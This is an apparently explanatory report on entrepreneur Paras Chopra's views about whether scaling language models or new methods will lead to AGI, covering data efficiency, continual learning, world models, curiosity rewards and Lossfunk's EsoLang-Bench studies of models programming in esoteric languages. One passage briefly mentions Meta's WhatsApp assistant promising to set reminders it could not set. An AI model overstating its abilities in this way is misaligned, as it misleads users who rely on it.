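# Paras Chopra on Paths to AGI: Scaling Language Models or Finding New Methods

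## Who Paras Chopra is and what he has said about scaling and AGI

Paras Chopra is an Indian software entrepreneur who founded Lossfunk, an AI research lab in Bangalore. He made his name with Wingify, whose main product lets companies test two versions of a web page on real visitors and keep the better one. He started Wingify in 2009 and built it without outside investment, and the private equity firm Everstone later bought it for $200 million, according to Inc42's *Paras Chopra Plans Reasoning Model AI Lab After Leaving Wingfy*. Another of his start-ups, Nintee, used AI to help people build better habits and then turned to education. It lasted a year, and he returned most of the money to its investors. On Lossfunk's website he calls himself a "newly-minted AI researcher", which seems accurate. He told *Innovators Playground*, a podcast from NPCI, the operator of India's retail payment systems,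 that he did research in computational biology and machine learning as an undergraduate and then spent the next 15 years on Wingify.

People who work on AI disagree about whether the methods behind today's chatbots will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if developers keep enlarging the models, or whether AGI needs a different method. Chopra's public remarks bear on this question.

### The terms of the debate

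A language model (or LLM, for large language model) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving such a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), data and computation, while keeping the basic method the same. Scaling has worked so far. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news site Transformer found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, and attributed much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude strategy could not produce superintelligence.

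Whether reasoning models count as more scaling or as a new method is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024. Developers hold on to the same kind of network as in earlier language models but add a new training signal through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, so that it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, but say researchers do not agree on what would qualify. A working definition that fits most of the debate is AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

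People who doubt that scaling will be enough usually point to an ability they think the models lack. One such ability is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, treats it as one possible definition of intelligence and measures it by how much data a learner must see in a field before it can work there competently. Another is continual learning, which means learning from new experience during use and retaining it without losing older knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as a major advantage that people still have over AI. A model can adapt to examples in its prompt (in-context learning), but its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same place.

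Three more terms come up often. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A person uses one when they move a glass away from the edge of a table before it falls. Open-ended exploration is a search that keeps producing new and learnable things instead of optimising for one fixed goal; biological evolution is the usual example. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, for instance by running code, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

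### Lossfunk and its research questions

Chopra (2025) wrote on Bluesky on 4 November that he had spent roughly six months on research at Lossfunk. He planned no product. *Zero Shot*, a podcast from the Indian business publication The Ken, describes the lab as a place for independent researchers to ask foundational questions away from the pressures of universities and big technology companies. Chopra explained in the NPCI interview that academics must publish, which favours small, safe steps, and that researchers at the large AI companies mostly adjust what already exists. He thinks neither approach will produce the next breakthrough: "You won't get it by just replicating what's already there."

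Lossfunk publishes a list of the questions it wants to work on. Five of its topics bear directly on AGI:

- what AGI is, and how to create it
- how to solve continual learning
- how to achieve sample efficiency
- how to build agents that can do long tasks "without getting derailed"
- how to model novelty mathematically

These are questions, so they show little about what Chopra has concluded. Asking how to solve continual learning assumes that nobody has solved it yet, but the solution could be a larger language model or a modest change in how developers train one, as well as a new kind of network. Chopra could also be interested in novelty and still believe that language models can produce it, and settling whether they can would require a definition of novelty. The first question is broader still and leaves open what AGI means, so he starts without a fixed target against which to judge scaling.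 The same list includes questions about whether there is a mathematical multiverse and what an ant colony can teach us about consciousness, so a topic's presence on it shows little more than curiosity.

The questions shape the lab's work. Chopra told NPCI that the full list has almost 50 themes, and that anyone who wants to work at Lossfunk must first write a research plan that fits one of them. According to mvakde's *Thoughts on AGI Essays*, he also asked applicants to a longer programme to comment on two documents, and the instructions invited disagreement. Lossfunk's papers include a test of reasoning in unfamiliar programming languages and an account of four attempts at automated research. The lab has listed others in preparation on continual learning and on learning chess efficiently.

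### 2025: efficient reasoning models

Chopra's first statements about an AI lab predate Lossfunk and were fairly close to the mainstream of the field. On 31 January 2025 he announced on X that he was starting something soon and invited people to join him in making "state-of-the-art AI models for the world" from India. SuperX, a site that collects popular posts, preserves the text. He told prospective recruits that the lab would concentrate on reasoning models. "If we crack superintelligent reasoning models that think creatively," he said in the announcement that Inc42 quoted, there would be a real chance of solving problems such as poverty and cancer.

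A few days later, Ghosh (2025) reported in *Wingify's Chopra eyes tech subsidy for new AI venture* that Chopra wanted access to government-subsidised GPUs, the chips used to train large models. He planned to build a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, and to fund the venture with his proceeds from the Wingify sale.

The line about superintelligence was a recruiting pitch that began with "if", not a forecast. Still, it implies that the reasoning model could plausibly lead to superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that language models are a dead end.

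In early 2025, Chopra already differed from the large American labs on cost. They had billion-dollar budgets for GPUs and he did not, so he planned to compete on efficiency and hoped that scarcity would push his team towards new ideas. Inc42 lists five routes he had in mind. Four can get more out of the existing kind of model: distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one; pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little; reinforcement learning; and the use of external tools. The fifth, neurosymbolic reasoning, joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules, and would change what kind of system the model is.

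Chopra's Bluesky posts that autumn concern the behaviour of particular models. On 2 November 2025 he reported that a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, will follow them anyway if the prompt is laid out like a chat. He attributed this to such models having learned from the many online discussions of chat formats. The next day he mocked Meta because its WhatsApp assistant had promised to set reminders that it could not set, and suggested that the company fix this before creating superintelligence. The first post is a small point in favour of text prediction, since it had taught the model more than users might expect. The second is a complaint about a product flaw that Meta could fix without a new theory of intelligence. Neither post tells us much about what he thought scaling could achieve.

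### April 2026: "orthogonal directions"

The fullest account of his position comes from a podcast interview with Dilip Asbe, the head of NPCI, released by NPCI on 2 April 2026. By then Chopra had turned against the sort of plan he had announced 14 months earlier. When Asbe asked how Indian companies could compete with the foundation models of the big technology firms, Chopra answered that within the same paradigm "it's impossible to compete". India has several tens of thousands of GPUs equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI work, while the United States has millions. Chopra said that by the time India catches up on "the current paradigm which is LLMs, transformers", the leaders will have moved on. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. He guessed that when India reaches what it regards as the frontier, it will probably be where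 the United States and China were two years earlier.

He concluded that India should explore "orthogonal directions", meaning research that differs fundamentally from what the leaders do. His example was the human brain, which he said runs on about 20 watts while LLMs need whole cities' worth of electricity. He said anyone who found out how the brain manages this would change the field. He agreed with Asbe that India should also keep using and building on current models, but he found orthogonal research lacking.

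This argument is about India's chances and implies little about AGI. Someone certain that scaling will produce AGI could accept every step of it. They would add that the United States or China will get there first, and that trying a different method, though unlikely to work, is the best option left to a country with few chips.

The argument needs one technical assumption, that a different and far cheaper method exists. The brain is decent evidence for this, since it shows that general intelligence can run on very little power. But the comparison of wattages is looser than it sounds, because twenty watts is what one brain draws while it works, whereas a city's worth of electricity would cover both training the models and answering millions of people at once. Efficiency is also different from capability, so a method can waste energy and data and still reach AGI if somebody pays for it.

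The brain was the first topic Chopra named when Asbe asked for his main obsessions. He told NPCI that people also differ from LLMs in sample efficiency, the amount of data they need to generalise. He thinks the brain's principles are "quite different from what current LLMs do". That is his most direct remark about the method itself, though he did not claim that the difference will keep LLMs from AGI. He also wondered whether a creature can be intelligent without language. If it can, text may be an odd place to look for the whole of intelligence, but he left the question open.

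He then offered a separate idea that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate. The human brain has stayed much the same for perhaps 100,000 years, he said, yet most progress in culture and technology came in the last thousand. He concludes that individual intelligence can't explain the difference, and suspects that the way civilisation accumulates what people learn does. By analogy, the intelligence of AI may lie in the "ecosystem" around a model, including its data and tools, and "we might be looking at the wrong unit when we look at LLMs". If he is right, AI might also advance a long way by putting existing models in a better setting, without bigger models or a new kind of network. The historical analogy is suggestive at most, because the minds that achieved far more in a richer culture already had whatever the brain supplies.

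His expectations for current AI companies sound surprisingly bullish by comparison. He told NPCI that they "have automated away intelligence itself", and that as their models improve they might create an AI entrepreneur that looks for unmet needs and builds products to meet them. He said intelligence "is and will become a commodity". This led to the one change of mind he explicitly announced. He used to think young people should study foundational subjects such as physics and mathematics. Now he expects AI to automate much of that work, and he would tell a student to develop resilience and the capacity for hard work instead.

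Chopra believes that language models will take over a great deal of paid intellectual work, and also that the brain works on better principles. These beliefs don't obviously contradict each other, and they mean that his case for new methods does not rest on a low opinion of the current ones. He gave no date for AGI. When asked to think about students five or ten years ahead, he said that it was "hard to predict even a quarter from now".

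Chopra emphasized efficiency throughout the period from early 2025 to April 2026, but his reason for doing so changed. At first he saw it as a way to build competitive reasoning models on a small budget. Later it became a reason to look for a different paradigm. He cited the gap in computing power and the speed at which the leaders were moving, not any experiment in which scaling had failed. In these statements, he did not credit any one model with changing his mind or respond to the release of OpenAI's o1 or GPT-5, or of R1 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

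His later posts mention newer systems without returning to the larger question. On 13 June 2026, in a post that SuperX preserves, he wondered how Anthropic staff without US citizenship felt when they lost access to Fable, a model they had helped create. On 3 November he described using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce another person's project. The program located a live webcam near Southampton by combining the changing pitch of passing aircraft with public data on their positions. Chopra found it "crazy that this works at all", and crazier that he had replicated it within a few hours. The episode is evidence of how quickly an agent can help a capable person carry out a known plan, but not of whether the agent could have come up with the plan itself.

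## What language models may lack: efficient learning, continual learning and novelty

mvakde, who published an answer to Chopra's question about the two documents, names their authors only as Suchir and Tyler. Tyler, who is probably the economist Tyler Cowen, argues that human and social constraints will slow AI's effects. Suchir argues in *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unfinished draft from 2024, that scaling will not produce AGI at all. He writes that he joined OpenAI in 2020. That fits Suchir Balaji, a researcher who later left the company and criticised its use of copyrighted text, but neither document gives a surname.

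Chopra invited disagreement with both essays, so choosing them doesn't mean he endorses them. Suchir's essay is still worth examining closely because it gives arguments about data efficiency and novelty, which appear only as questions in Lossfunk's list.

### Intelligence as a slope

Suchir starts by separating capability, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how fast its capability rises with the amount of data it has trained on. By this standard AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is less intelligent than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because AlphaGo has no general ability to learn.

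He illustrates this with an imaginary internet vastly larger than ours. He says an n-gram model, which only counts which words tend to follow which, could be trained on that much text to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a trillion dollars a year. He would still call it less intelligent than GPT-4. His definition is consistent, but it means that a language model's achievements can count as evidence against him only if we also know how much data went into it. It also means that a machine could do most intellectual work without being intelligent in his sense. If AGI requires the ability to learn as well as to do that work, his argument is about the ability to learn.

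Suchir then ranks methods by how well they generalise. Memorisation is level 1, "shallow" methods such as simple classifiers are level 2, and deep learning, which includes language models, is level 3. He speculates that the brain is at an undiscovered level 4. He says a method cannot reach the next level by learning, so a larger network trained on more text gains skills but keeps roughly the same slope. His example is GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam but not win at tic-tac-toe, supposedly because its training data covered the bar exam far better.

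The whole case against scaling depends on the claim that a method can't move up a level, which Suchir never really argues for. He promises the "fundamental reasons" in a later section, but the draft still has a question mark in place of that section's number. mvakde agreed with him about scaling in the application, but added in December 2025 that they now had "a more nuanced take".

Suchir's level 4 is also not obviously the low-computation method that Chopra hopes to find by studying the brain. Suchir guesses that it needs about 10^15 operations per token (a word or part of one) in training, against 10^11 for deep learning. Because that is 10,000 times more computation per token, level 4 would save computation overall only if it needed less than one ten-thousandth of the data.

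Suchir doesn't think language models fall short because they lack a body or richer senses. Writing code requires neither, and a screenshot of a program contains no more useful information than its text. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and still became, in his words, "perfectly intelligent". He expects that connecting today's models to robots would mostly expose where they fail to generalise.

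A common reply is that training a language model is like evolution, and that human learning should be compared with in-context learning, which may need only a few examples. Suchir answers that evolution left us a genome, a short program for building a learner, which has no room to store what our ancestors experienced and so is more like the code that trains a model than the trained model. He regards in-context learning as quick pattern matching that depends on the training data, so a model trained only on 10-token documents would not be able to handle 10,000 tokens.

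I don't think this last point settles much, because human learning also depends heavily on what people already know.

A model trained on a lot of code can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Lossfunk has used unfamiliar programming languages to test how far this ability extends.

### How much data a larger model could save

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Larger models learn more from each token, so a large enough model might close the gap. A scaling law from 2022 gives a way to check this.

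Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many language models and fitted a formula to the results, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Take a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and then suppose that it could have infinitely many parameters:

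1. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more data, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b.
2. The parameter term is therefore b/a = 0.82 times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 × B/D^b.
3. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is any worse.
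4. If D′ is the new amount of data, (D/D′)^b = 1.82, so D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

An infinitely large model would thus need about 8.5 times less data. In June 2026, Patel rounded this factor to 10 and used the argument to conclude that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Suchir had included a figure of about 9 in his draft, but as a caveat, because it is a small sign that scale does improve data efficiency. Even if the gap is only 50,000-fold, dividing it by 8.5 still leaves a gap of almost 6,000-fold.

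Patel is mostly right that different constants would not change the nature of the result. With a at 0.34, the factor stays below 19 whatever the value of b. The starting point matters more. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have good reason to train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends. If the parameter term is twice the data term, infinite size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 50, which is much more than 8.5 but still far too little.

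The formula also describes one training recipe, which developers keep changing. Better recipes have reached a lower loss with the same amount of computation, so constants from 2022 are a poor guide to future models. These gains are weaker evidence of better data efficiency, because a recipe can reduce the computation needed without reducing the data needed.

### Evolution, childhood and replay

Some of the most dramatic comparisons are unfair to AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, written partly in reply to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points out that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects and people move. The post cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the familiar features of a simple video game, such as its ladders and monsters. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised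 version, compared with under 2 minutes for the original.

Machines can also learn more from each experience by replaying it. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns a model of each game, plans with it, and reuses old experience to keep learning. After about two hours of play per game, its average score across 26 Atari games was above the human baseline, though people still did better on many games that required long exploration. Brains seem to replay experience too, so the post counts replay as part of the human advantage.

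Byrnes objected in the comments that replaying memories does not increase the total amount of data a brain gets, because people are mostly not paying attention to anything new while they do it. He also noted that people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, although he estimated that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. That makes it hard to explain the gap by how much children see.

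Patel has a better argument against the appeal to evolution and childhood. A trained language model also has prior knowledge, yet teaching it each further skill still takes hundreds of human experts to write examples and mark answers. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. So prior knowledge probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. The LessWrong post predicts that known techniques will close most of the rest, usually by using more computation.

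### Continual learning

A neural network stores different skills in many of the same weights. Training on something new changes those weights, and the new examples don't indicate which old skills to preserve. Networks therefore tend to forget earlier material quickly and drastically, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains.

Developers can work around this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, by freezing the model and training a small set of additional weights, or by letting the model keep notes in a database. Transformer describes a more ambitious attempt by Google, called Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve the old. Google tested it on a model with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told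 Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a sensible standard for whether an agent's notes count as learning: the stored experience must remain usable and improve later behaviour without unnecessary damage to abilities that are still useful. If a coding agent records that a command failed, the note counts as learning only once the agent finds it in a later task and avoids the mistake. The paper adds an outer loop in which the agent also learns from the results what to store and when to look it up.

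Researchers disagree about whether these abilities require a new kind of model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating a model's weights may be closer than people assume. If either is right, it would weaken the argument that language models are a dead end.

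Lossfunk planned a paper on continual learning, titled *Topological Quantized Memory for Continual Learning*, and one on chess, titled *How Many Games Make a Master?* Neither is among the selected papers on a later version of its site, and no results from either were available for this report.

### World models

A system with a good world model can simulate actions before taking them, which is most useful when real attempts are slow or expensive. The LessWrong post describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside the simulation and learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. Language models learn something about how the world works from text, but their developers don't usually train them on simulated experience in this way.

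Chopra has co-authored two papers on related problems. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks to predict the behaviour of a chemical reaction, a fast-moving gas and a bouncing ball. Such networks can be much faster than conventional simulators, but they make mistakes without warning at sudden events such as shock waves. To catch these mistakes, the method predicts the same future state twice, once in a single jump and once in two jumps of half the length. If the predictions differ a lot, the network is probably wrong, and a conventional simulator can take over.

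On the chemical reaction and the gas, the network alone ran 26 to 72 times faster than the simulators. Handing the quarter of cases with the largest disagreement to the simulators roughly halved the remaining error. The warning signal failed in one test, when the ball's bounciness and gravity were far outside the training range. This is useful engineering, but the network is a world model only in a narrow sense. It learned from simulators whose physics people had already worked out, and it did not choose actions or discover the rules of an unfamiliar world.

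The other paper is more relevant to agents. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models that process images play games better when they also get a list of objects and their positions. Three models played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with the game paused at every frame so that speed did not matter. The list was either written by the model or taken from the game's memory, which gave exact positions. The table shows each model's Space Invaders scores and its accuracy at listing objects across all three games (1 is perfect).

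| Model | Accuracy of own list | Screen only | Screen and own list | Screen and exact list | Exact list only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.715 | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.189 | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.124 | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |

Every model did much better when given the screen and an exact list of the objects on it, so much of the trouble was in locating objects rather than deciding what to do about them. Claude could write a fairly good list itself and benefited from it, but errors in the other two models' lists misled them. The exact scores don't deserve much weight, because each condition had only two runs and the models are now well behind the best. The lists describe the current screen and don't predict what happens next, although Lossfunk's earlier site filed the paper under world models. Still, the results suggest that better perception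 can improve an agent a good deal without a new theory of intelligence.

### Novelty and open-ended exploration

Suchir thinks a better learner would also need a reason to explore. An agent that always moves closer to the exit of a maze will get stuck in the first corner where it has to move away from the exit to make progress. Similarly, he says, mathematicians spent centuries developing ideas because they found them interesting, and some of those ideas eventually made it possible to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

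He proposes to reward an agent for improving its understanding of what it has already seen:

$$n_i = \log p_i(d_{1:i-1}) - \log p_{i-1}(d_{1:i-1})$$

The data d are the agent's past observations, and p is the probability that its model of the world gives them. The novelty reward n is how much better the latest model predicts the past than the previous model did. For example, an agent that has seen 01010101 and treats each digit as a coin toss gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 256, so it needs 8 bits to encode it. If the agent notices the alternation and predicts each digit with 90% confidence, it needs only about 1.2 bits and gets a reward of 6.8. The agent gets no reward in the long run from random noise, which has no pattern to find, or from a blank page, which leaves nothing more to learn.

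Suchir then combines this with the ordinary reward u for getting closer to a goal, as r = (1 − α)u + αn. A higher α makes the agent more curious. mvakde liked the idea but wondered whether the formula would get an agent out of a dead end, and suggested that α should rise when progress slows. Another difficulty is that the formula rewards any pattern the agent can learn, however trivial, so it does little to identify which discoveries are worth making.

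Curiosity rewards also work with existing neural networks. According to the LessWrong post, they helped the Agent57 system beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including some where rewards are very rare. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness in terms of novelty and learnability, and argue that any superhuman AI must have it. They propose building it on top of foundation models, so someone can consider open-ended exploration essential and still expect language models to be part of AGI.

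That seems compatible with what Chopra has said. Lossfunk's later site defines intelligent systems as those that achieve their goals "even in situations that they haven't encountered before". It groups curiosity and exploration with continual learning, and world models with creativity. It also says the lab wants to use biology to go beyond current AI, but not whether that means replacing language models or adding to them.

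### How long a new method might take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI need not be far away even if language models lack something essential. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years will probably last about n more. In the version he uses, there is a 25% chance that the wait for a new advance ends within n/3 years. The transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning about sixteen, so there would be a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within about three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five.

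This is a very rough way to forecast. It relies on a few hand-picked milestones, and even an advance as large as the transformer might not be enough for AGI. But it shows that "we need a new method" and "AGI is decades away" are separate claims.

In June, Patel left open whether AI that learns inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems, including inefficient learning. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. If he is right, language models could help to overcome whatever limitations they have.

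Alexander adds that the leading labs already have enormous computing power and could quickly apply it to any promising new method. This is a problem for Chopra's hope that India can compete by exploring different directions, because an Indian lab that found such a method first might have only a short time before the American and Chinese labs overtook it.

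## Testing reasoning with unfamiliar programming languages

A language model that can reason about programs should be able to apply what it knows to a language it has hardly seen, while one that mostly recalls code from its training data should do badly. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), released in March, is a test based on this idea. Chopra wrote it with Aman Sharma of Lossfunk, the first author, so its conclusions may not exactly match Chopra's own views.

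The test uses esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses for real work. AI companies therefore have little reason to train on them. Sharma and Chopra found 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public code repositories for these languages than for Python. When they revised the paper in May, they counted topic labels instead and found 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer. Brainfuck was the most common of the five languages, with about 2,000 repositories, so the models have almost certainly seen some of it.

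### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Brainfuck has eight single-character commands. A program works on a row of cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` increase and decrease the current cell by one, `,` reads a character of input and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero. The language has no names for values and no command for adding two numbers.

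This program adds 2 and 3 and prints the answer:

```
++>+++[-<+>]++++++++[-<++++++>]<.
```

| Code | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| `++` | Add 1 twice | 2 | 0 |
| `>+++` | Move right, add 1 three times | 2 | 3 |
| `[-<+>]` | Move the 3 across, one unit at a time | 5 | 0 |
| `++++++++` | Count to 8 in the second cell | 5 | 8 |
| `[-<++++++>]` | Add 6 to the first cell, eight times | 53 | 0 |
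| `<.` | Move left and print character number 53, which is "5" | 53 | 0 |

More than half of the program deals with printing, because computers store the character "5" as the number 53. It also works only for one-digit answers. The benchmark's version of this problem, which counts as easy and takes one line in Python, requires "12" for the input "5 7" and "7" for the input "-3 10". A solution in this language has to recognise the space and the minus sign, assemble the digits into numbers, and split the sum into digits again. Numbers above 255 don't fit in one cell.

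### The March results

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 in each of four tiers. An easy problem might be to reverse a string, and a medium one to compute a factorial. The hard tier includes counting the primes up to a given number, and the extra-hard tier includes finding the longest rising subsequence in a list. A program solves a problem only if its output is exactly right in all six test cases.

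Sharma and Chopra tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They prompted each model in five ways, always with documentation for the language. One prompt had no examples and another had three solved ones. In a third method, self-scaffolding, the model saw its program's output and could revise the program up to five times. A fourth method added a critic to this feedback, and a fifth added both a planner and a critic.

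The table shows the best score any of the five models reached with the first three methods. One problem is worth 1.25 percentage points.

| Language | What its programs look like | No examples | Three examples | Interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, read in four directions | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols and a row of cells | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
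| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model solved any problem above the easy tier. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of programs broke the rules of the language, and wrong answers were the bigger problem. In Whitespace and Unlambda, 90–100% of attempts were not valid programs.

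Sharma and Chopra compare these scores with the 85–95% that leading models get on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard Python tests. Those tests contain different problems, but that doesn't explain the gap, because models score close to 100% on the EsoLang-Bench problems when they can answer in Python or JavaScript. The overall averages are less reliable. The project site for *EsoLang-Bench* lists 3.8% for the best model, while a caption in the paper lists 6.2% for GPT-5.2, which is its score in Brainfuck alone. The paper's table shows that GPT-5.2 with interpreter feedback solved 17 of 400, or a little over 4%.

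They also tried two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck, the highest score in the study, but did worse in Befunge-98 than GPT-5.2 did with simple feedback. Across both languages, Codex solved 18 problems and GPT-5.2 solved 14, so Sharma and Chopra overstate the agents' advantage when they describe them as two to three times better than the other approaches.

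The two authors concluded that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". They repeated this in a version of *EsoLang-Bench* for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They also thought the complete failure above the easy tier pointed to fundamental limitations rather than a gap that gradual progress would close.

### Whether examples in the prompt helped

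Another workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* focuses on in-context learning. Adding three solved examples produced no statistically significant gain (p = 0.505), meaning that if examples made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Sharma and Chopra inferred that examples mainly activate what a model already knows rather than teach it anything new.

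That inference is too strong for the data. Across all models and languages, the scores amount to 26 solved problems out of 2,000 without examples and 31 with them. With so few successes, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The examples are also odd. The three that the May revision lists for Brainfuck are all problems from the benchmark, including the addition problem. A model could have copied the working solutions from its prompt, yet GPT-5.2 solved only two Brainfuck problems with them.

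Learning from interpreter feedback is also in-context learning, since the feedback reaches the model through the prompt. With it, GPT-5.2 solved nine Befunge-98 problems instead of two. The March study therefore provides some evidence that models can adapt to an unfamiliar language in context, though only to a limited extent.

### June 2026: agents that write generators

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six newer coding agents and got almost completely different results, which they reported in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Sharma was again the first author, and Chopra and Sushrut Thorat advised. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

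In one session, each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language and could keep its files between problems. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. Six hidden tests determined whether an answer was right.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
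| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

These scores are stable. The researchers ran every session three times, and no agent's total in a language varied by more than two problems.

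It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since March came from better models and how much from better testing conditions. The May revision's scores for GPT-5.4 without agent tools might help separate the two, but I wouldn't use them to judge the model. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they are identical to the March scores for GPT-5.2 under four prompting methods, and two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly.

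The spread between agents is some evidence for the original idea. All six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real Python projects. Kimi K2.5 is within three points of Opus 4.6 on that benchmark but trails it by more than 75 points on the unfamiliar languages. Ordinary coding tests evidently don't reveal this large difference between agents.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the prompt contained no hint of it.

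Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten code and failed. It then wrote a Python library that generates Brainfuck code and keeps track of the pointer. For example, if the pointer is at cell 2 and the total is in cell 7, telling the library to add 3 to the total produces five `>` and three `+`. The library also stores each decimal digit in its own cell, which gets around a single cell's limit of 255. The next submission was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Opus kept using the library for later problems.

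When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus solved fell from 64 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. They concluded that generators were a major cause of the high scores, which is probably right. But they enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command line, which may also have removed other ways for the agents to check their work. The generators did not have to be written in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

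Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. Detailed written advice did very little, but a small library of working helper code, with no solutions in it, made a big difference to two of the three:

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved without help | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
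| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apparently use such machinery but not reliably build it. Their improvement is also an example of in-context learning, much larger than any in the March study.

The conclusions in June were also much milder. Sharma and colleagues wrote that the strongest agents "do not only retrieve familiar patterns" but also work out how a language behaves by testing programs in it. They did not claim that the languages were truly new to the models, because they could not inspect the training data. In March, Sharma and Chopra had argued that success on the benchmark "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer". GPT-5.4 passed by that standard, but the standard was too generous, because a model could combine reasoning with Brainfuck idioms that it remembered. The verdict of memorisation had been too harsh for the same reason.

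### Unfamiliar or just awkward

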